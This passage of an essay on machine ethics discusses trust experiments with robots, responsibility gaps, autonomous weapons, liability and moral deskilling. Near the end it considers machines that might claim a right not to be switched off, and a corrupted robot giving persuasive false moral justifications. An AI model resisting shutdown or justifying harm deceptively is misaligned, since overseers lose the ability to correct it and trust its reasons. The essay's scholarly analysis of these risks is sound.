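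In the replies by Poulsen and colleagues, Rosas argues that unpredictability is morally risky only in a robot that can learn facts of every kind but has no moral directives. People can be trustworthy even when their exact behavior is unpredictable. A family can't predict what a good nurse will say to a frightened patient, but they can be confident she won't hit him. This answers the charge of inconsistency, although a fixed prohibition would provide the same confidence more simply.

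The Andersons hope people will trust their robots because the robots act on an open, consistent principle. Neely thinks trust requires less consistency than this, because people trust one another based on how they act most of the time.

Winfield doubts that ethical behaviour earns trust. He wants every robot, ethical or not, to explain itself in plain language. An elderly woman should be able to ask her robot why it did something, or what it would do if she fell. The answers would help her predict its behaviour, and she might come to trust any robot that kept doing what she expected, including one that ran on a timer.

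### What the experiments found

Recent experiments give Winfield some support. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) varied how well a robot explained itself and how legible and predictable its behaviour was. Explanations and legibility affected both people's trust in the robot's performance and their moral trust, which includes how ethical a robot seems. Predictability affected trust in its performance but had no significant effect on moral trust. This fits Roff and Danks's distinction, since predictability seems to earn only trust in performance.

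*Who Should I Believe?* (2025) found no significant effect of transparency or sociability on trust in a family healthcare robot that contradicted a person's memory. The p-value for differences in how ethical the robot seemed was 0.89, meaning chance alone would produce differences at least that large about 89% of the time. The result counts a little against Poulsen's proposal that designers earn trust by making a robot sociable and its ethics demonstrable.

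Fair behaviour made a clearer difference to trust in *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), where a Nao robot supported players in a game. The robot's average moral trust score was 4.21 when it supported the players equally, 2.55 when it was unfair early in the game and 2.64 when it was unfair late. But a robot can support two players equally by following a fixed rule, so these scores don't show that reasoning about fairness adds to trust.

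Two other findings from the game complicate the case for trust. Participants trusted Nao's performance more when its favouritism benefited them (5.00) than when it benefited the other player (4.38), so a robot can gain a user's trust by being unfair to someone else. They also answered "not applicable" to 41% of the questions about moral trust, compared with 5% of those about performance. Many apparently agreed with the critics that it makes little sense to ask about moral trust in a robot.

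The best evidence for giving robots something like ethical reasoning comes from *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, which reports three experiments with a total of 3,596 participants. The robots faced conflicts between norms and had to violate one. An explanation gives the reason for a robot's action, while a justification also includes the norms and values the action upheld. Justifications reduced people's disapproval and restored their trust more than explanations alone, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice.

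For the medicine robot, an explanation might be "I called the nurse because you had missed your tablet for six hours." A justification might add "and preventing serious harm to you mattered more than leaving you alone." A timer could have that sentence stored in advance. But Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* that a machine's explanations should reflect how it actually reached its decision. A timer doesn't compare harm with privacy, so its honest justification would be "The people who designed me decided that preventing serious harm matters more." Researchers could usefully test whether that restores trust as well as a justification in the robot's own name.

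People don't accept every justification from a robot. In a study by Vonasch, a person or a robot made the odd offer of a cookie together with $2, and justified it by saying it had already eaten cookies with friends. People found this implausible from a robot, and the more implausible they found it, the more they suspected hidden costs and the less they trusted the robot. A care robot that claims to have worried about someone all night could have the same problem.

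Talking may also repair trust less effectively than compensation. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) reported an online experiment in which moral violations damaged moral trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again more than other violations did, and compensation repaired the damage most effectively.

### Who answers for the robot?

A robot owns nothing, so compensation has to come from a person or a company. Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, oppose treating computer systems as moral agents and want responsibility to stay "tethered to humans".

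In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2016) argues that people choose what kinds of robots they build, so they can't treat a robot's moral status as a fact they have to discover and accept. Because they control whether and how to make a robot, they are responsible for it, and blaming it for what they designed it to do would disown that responsibility. They are also responsible when it behaves in ways they didn't expect. If a man loses control of his dog and it kills a child, a court won't convict him of murder, but it can hold him accountable for negligence. Bryson worries that if people blamed machines instead, citizens might, for instance, blame a robot for needless deaths in a war and let the politician who sent it escape blame.

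Bryson's argument is convincing about blame, but it doesn't rule out ethical reasoning in the modest sense. She accepts that people can program machines to recognise socially acceptable actions and choose accordingly, but she opposes building machines that people would owe something to or hold responsible in place of their makers. The Andersons largely agree, since they want the blame for a robot's unethical behaviour to fall on the people who designed and built it.

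Responsibility is harder to assign when a robot's makers took reasonable care. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn as they operate create a "responsibility gap", because nobody can predict or control them well enough to deserve the blame for what they do. Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Such a weapon might do something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong target, its commander didn't choose the target, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that it is wrong to use the weapon if nobody can fairly take the blame.

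The commander seems to bear too little blame in this argument. If she knew that the weapon might attack civilians and released it near a village anyway, she is responsible for taking that risk. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* supports this reply, arguing that a weapon's unpredictability limits where and how an army may use it but doesn't justify a verdict on all autonomous weapons. It is harder to blame a commander who had good evidence that the weapon was safe. Charging her with recklessness would be wrong, and the families of the dead may feel that nobody has been held responsible for a massacre.

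Formosa and Ryan think the law can fill such gaps by making manufacturers or owners fully liable for driverless cars, or by requiring every user to pay a tax or insurance premium that covers the victims. They accept that this may leave a "retribution gap", because insurance doesn't satisfy people who want to see somebody punished. Compensation and a safer design are probably what victims need most after most accidents with care robots and cars, but they are a much less adequate answer to a war crime.

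The law would first have to be clear. Reiter and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the EU's AI Act and various American proposals dealt poorly with harm from artificial moral agents because they lacked clear guidelines on liability. The researchers suggest special insurance or corporate responsibility rules, so that companies can't use the machines as scapegoats. That risk is real, because participants in the experiments on justifications blamed the robot for its choice even as they judged it competent to decide.

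Full liability would also give manufacturers a reason to find out whether ethical reasoning works. A company that had to pay for every injury would install it if it prevented more harm than a timer. But few people sue over being patronised, so the company would save money by having the robot call the nurse about every refusal, and the old man would lose his privacy without compensation.

### Does a record of reasons help?

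Whether ethical reasoning widens the responsibility gap depends on how much the robot decides for itself. Suppose an old man refuses an important tablet, the robot doesn't call the nurse in time, and he ends up in hospital, where his daughter wants to know who made the mistake.

| How the robot decides | What its log could show | Who made the moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Six-hour timer | The alert wasn't due yet | Whoever set the timer |
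| A principle like EthEl's | The doctor's figures, the clause that applied and the cases behind it | The ethicists who approved the cases |
| AI model told to respect wishes and prevent serious harm | A written explanation, which may not match how the model decided | Nobody, for this particular case |

The explicit principle makes it easier to find the mistake than the AI model does. The doctor may have entered the wrong figure, or the ethicists may have given too much weight to autonomy. But a mistake is even easier to trace with the timer. Leaving a decision open until the robot faces it widens the gap in responsibility, and designers do that because they can't settle every case in advance.

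A record of moral reasons is most valuable where results are hard to judge. Cave and colleagues compare an AI system that recommends patients for one cancer treatment with another that manages every treatment decision in a hospital. The hospital can judge the first by counting deaths and unnecessary treatments. The second has to decide which groups of patients get priority, and counting deaths can't show whether it chose fairly. Doctors would need to see its reasons to challenge them. They could also challenge a published priority list, if it were possible to write one that covered the whole hospital.

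Armies can assign responsibility even if a weapon can't explain its decisions. For example, overriding a block by Arkin's governor requires two signatures, which show who was responsible however the software reached its verdict. *Principles into Practice*, a set of cards on the military use of AI, connects Roff and Danks's account of trust with British military rules. It treats transparency as crucial to interpersonal trust and describes a requirement to assess AI systems throughout their working lives. Regulators have been more interested in control than in trust. According to McFarland, in *Reconciling Trust and Control*, the idea of relying on trust is "almost absent from regulatory discussions".

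Regulators may be right to be cautious, because people can trust a weapon too much. According to a 2020 article from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, even without a responsibility gap, autonomous weapons could make wars easier to start, harden soldiers to violence and encourage people to leave their own responsibility to the machine.

### Losing practice

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worry about moral deskilling, in which people get worse at moral judgement because machines do it for them. Following Aristotle, they suggest that gaining moral understanding through practice may be part of a good life, so people could be worse off even if the machines decided well.

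One worry is that people who leave ethical decisions to robots will get worse at making them. Poulsen compares this to Socrates' complaint that writing would make people forgetful, which he says nobody has shown to be true. He adds that people will always have one another to practise on. Formosa and Ryan take the worry more seriously, particularly in care work, but they think it would be perverse to keep making worse decisions just to stay in practice. The Andersons even hope that well-behaved robots could serve as role models.

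Cave and colleagues make the worry more precise with the "automation paradox". Automation hides people's incompetence by correcting their mistakes, erodes the skills of competent people, and tends to fail in unusual or difficult situations, so people have to take over when the task is hardest. Their evidence is an analogy with flying. Air France Flight 447 crashed after its pilots, who were used to automation, responded badly to a stall.

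The analogy is reasonable, since schools and medical courses teach moral reasoning much as they teach other skills. But a pilot on autopilot may hardly fly by hand at all, while a nurse who no longer decides when to accept a refusal still talks to patients all day and makes many other moral decisions, so her loss of skill would probably be narrower. Still, if she used to judge 20 refusals a week and now sees one every two weeks, always a difficult one, she may handle it worse than she would have before.

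Nurses would lose the same practice with a timer, so deskilling is mainly an argument against delegating decisions, however the machine makes them. Ethical reasoning could make deskilling worse by letting robots make decisions that fixed rules would have passed to a person. A care home could limit deskilling by having nurses judge some refusals themselves and then compare their answers with the robot's. This would take up some of the time the robot saves, but it would also help the home notice when the robot was wrong.

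### Costs to set against any gain

Cave and colleagues think there are good initial reasons to pursue machine ethics, but they ask whether ethical reasoning is a cost-effective way to get acceptable behaviour. A complicated environment isn't enough to justify it. An automated factory may have thousands of interacting parts and still need only one moral rule, to shut down when a person walks in. They think ethical reasoning becomes important under "moral complexity", where ethicists can't write one fully specific principle and designers can't list all the morally different situations. Even there, they would count several risks against it.

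One risk is that the reasoning fails or that someone corrupts it. As with driverless cars, every copy of the machine repeats the same small error. If 10,000 robots each handle one refusal a day and misjudge one in 200, they make 50 mistakes a day, possibly all in the same direction. Robots that follow fixed rules have this problem too, and mathematical proofs can catch only some of the errors in either kind of robot. Corruption may be worse in a robot that reasons. Winfield's team could turn a helpful robot into a harmful one by changing a single line of code, and Cave and colleagues fear that a corrupted machine could also give persuasive moral explanations for what it did. This is more worrying because, in the experiments on justifications, a good justification restored trust even among people who thought the robot was wrong.

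Another risk is that one group's values spread to every home. Some philosophers believe that certain dilemmas have no single right answer because the values in conflict can't be ranked. Different nurses will settle such a dilemma differently, but a fleet of robots will settle it the same way in every home, perhaps by a rule the programmers didn't realize they had chosen. A fleet of timers would have the same problem. Letting each resident's preferences guide the machine would reduce the problem in both cases, but not where two residents disagree.

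The last of their main risks, besides the loss of human responsibility, is that people might create machines with moral claims of their own. On some philosophical views, a being that can reason for itself about what to do deserves respect for that reason alone. Such a machine might then have claims on people, possibly including a right not to be switched off. This risk doesn't arise with EthEl, which only subtracts a few numbers, and would never arise with a timer, but it could become serious with far more sophisticated machines.

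Cave and colleagues don't think these risks rule out machine ethics. They want researchers to find ways to manage the risks, or regulators to restrict automated moral reasoning to low-risk settings, which is milder than the moratorium the critics want. But in low-risk settings, there is usually less harm for ethical reasoning to prevent, and the robot usually has time to ask someone, such as a nurse.
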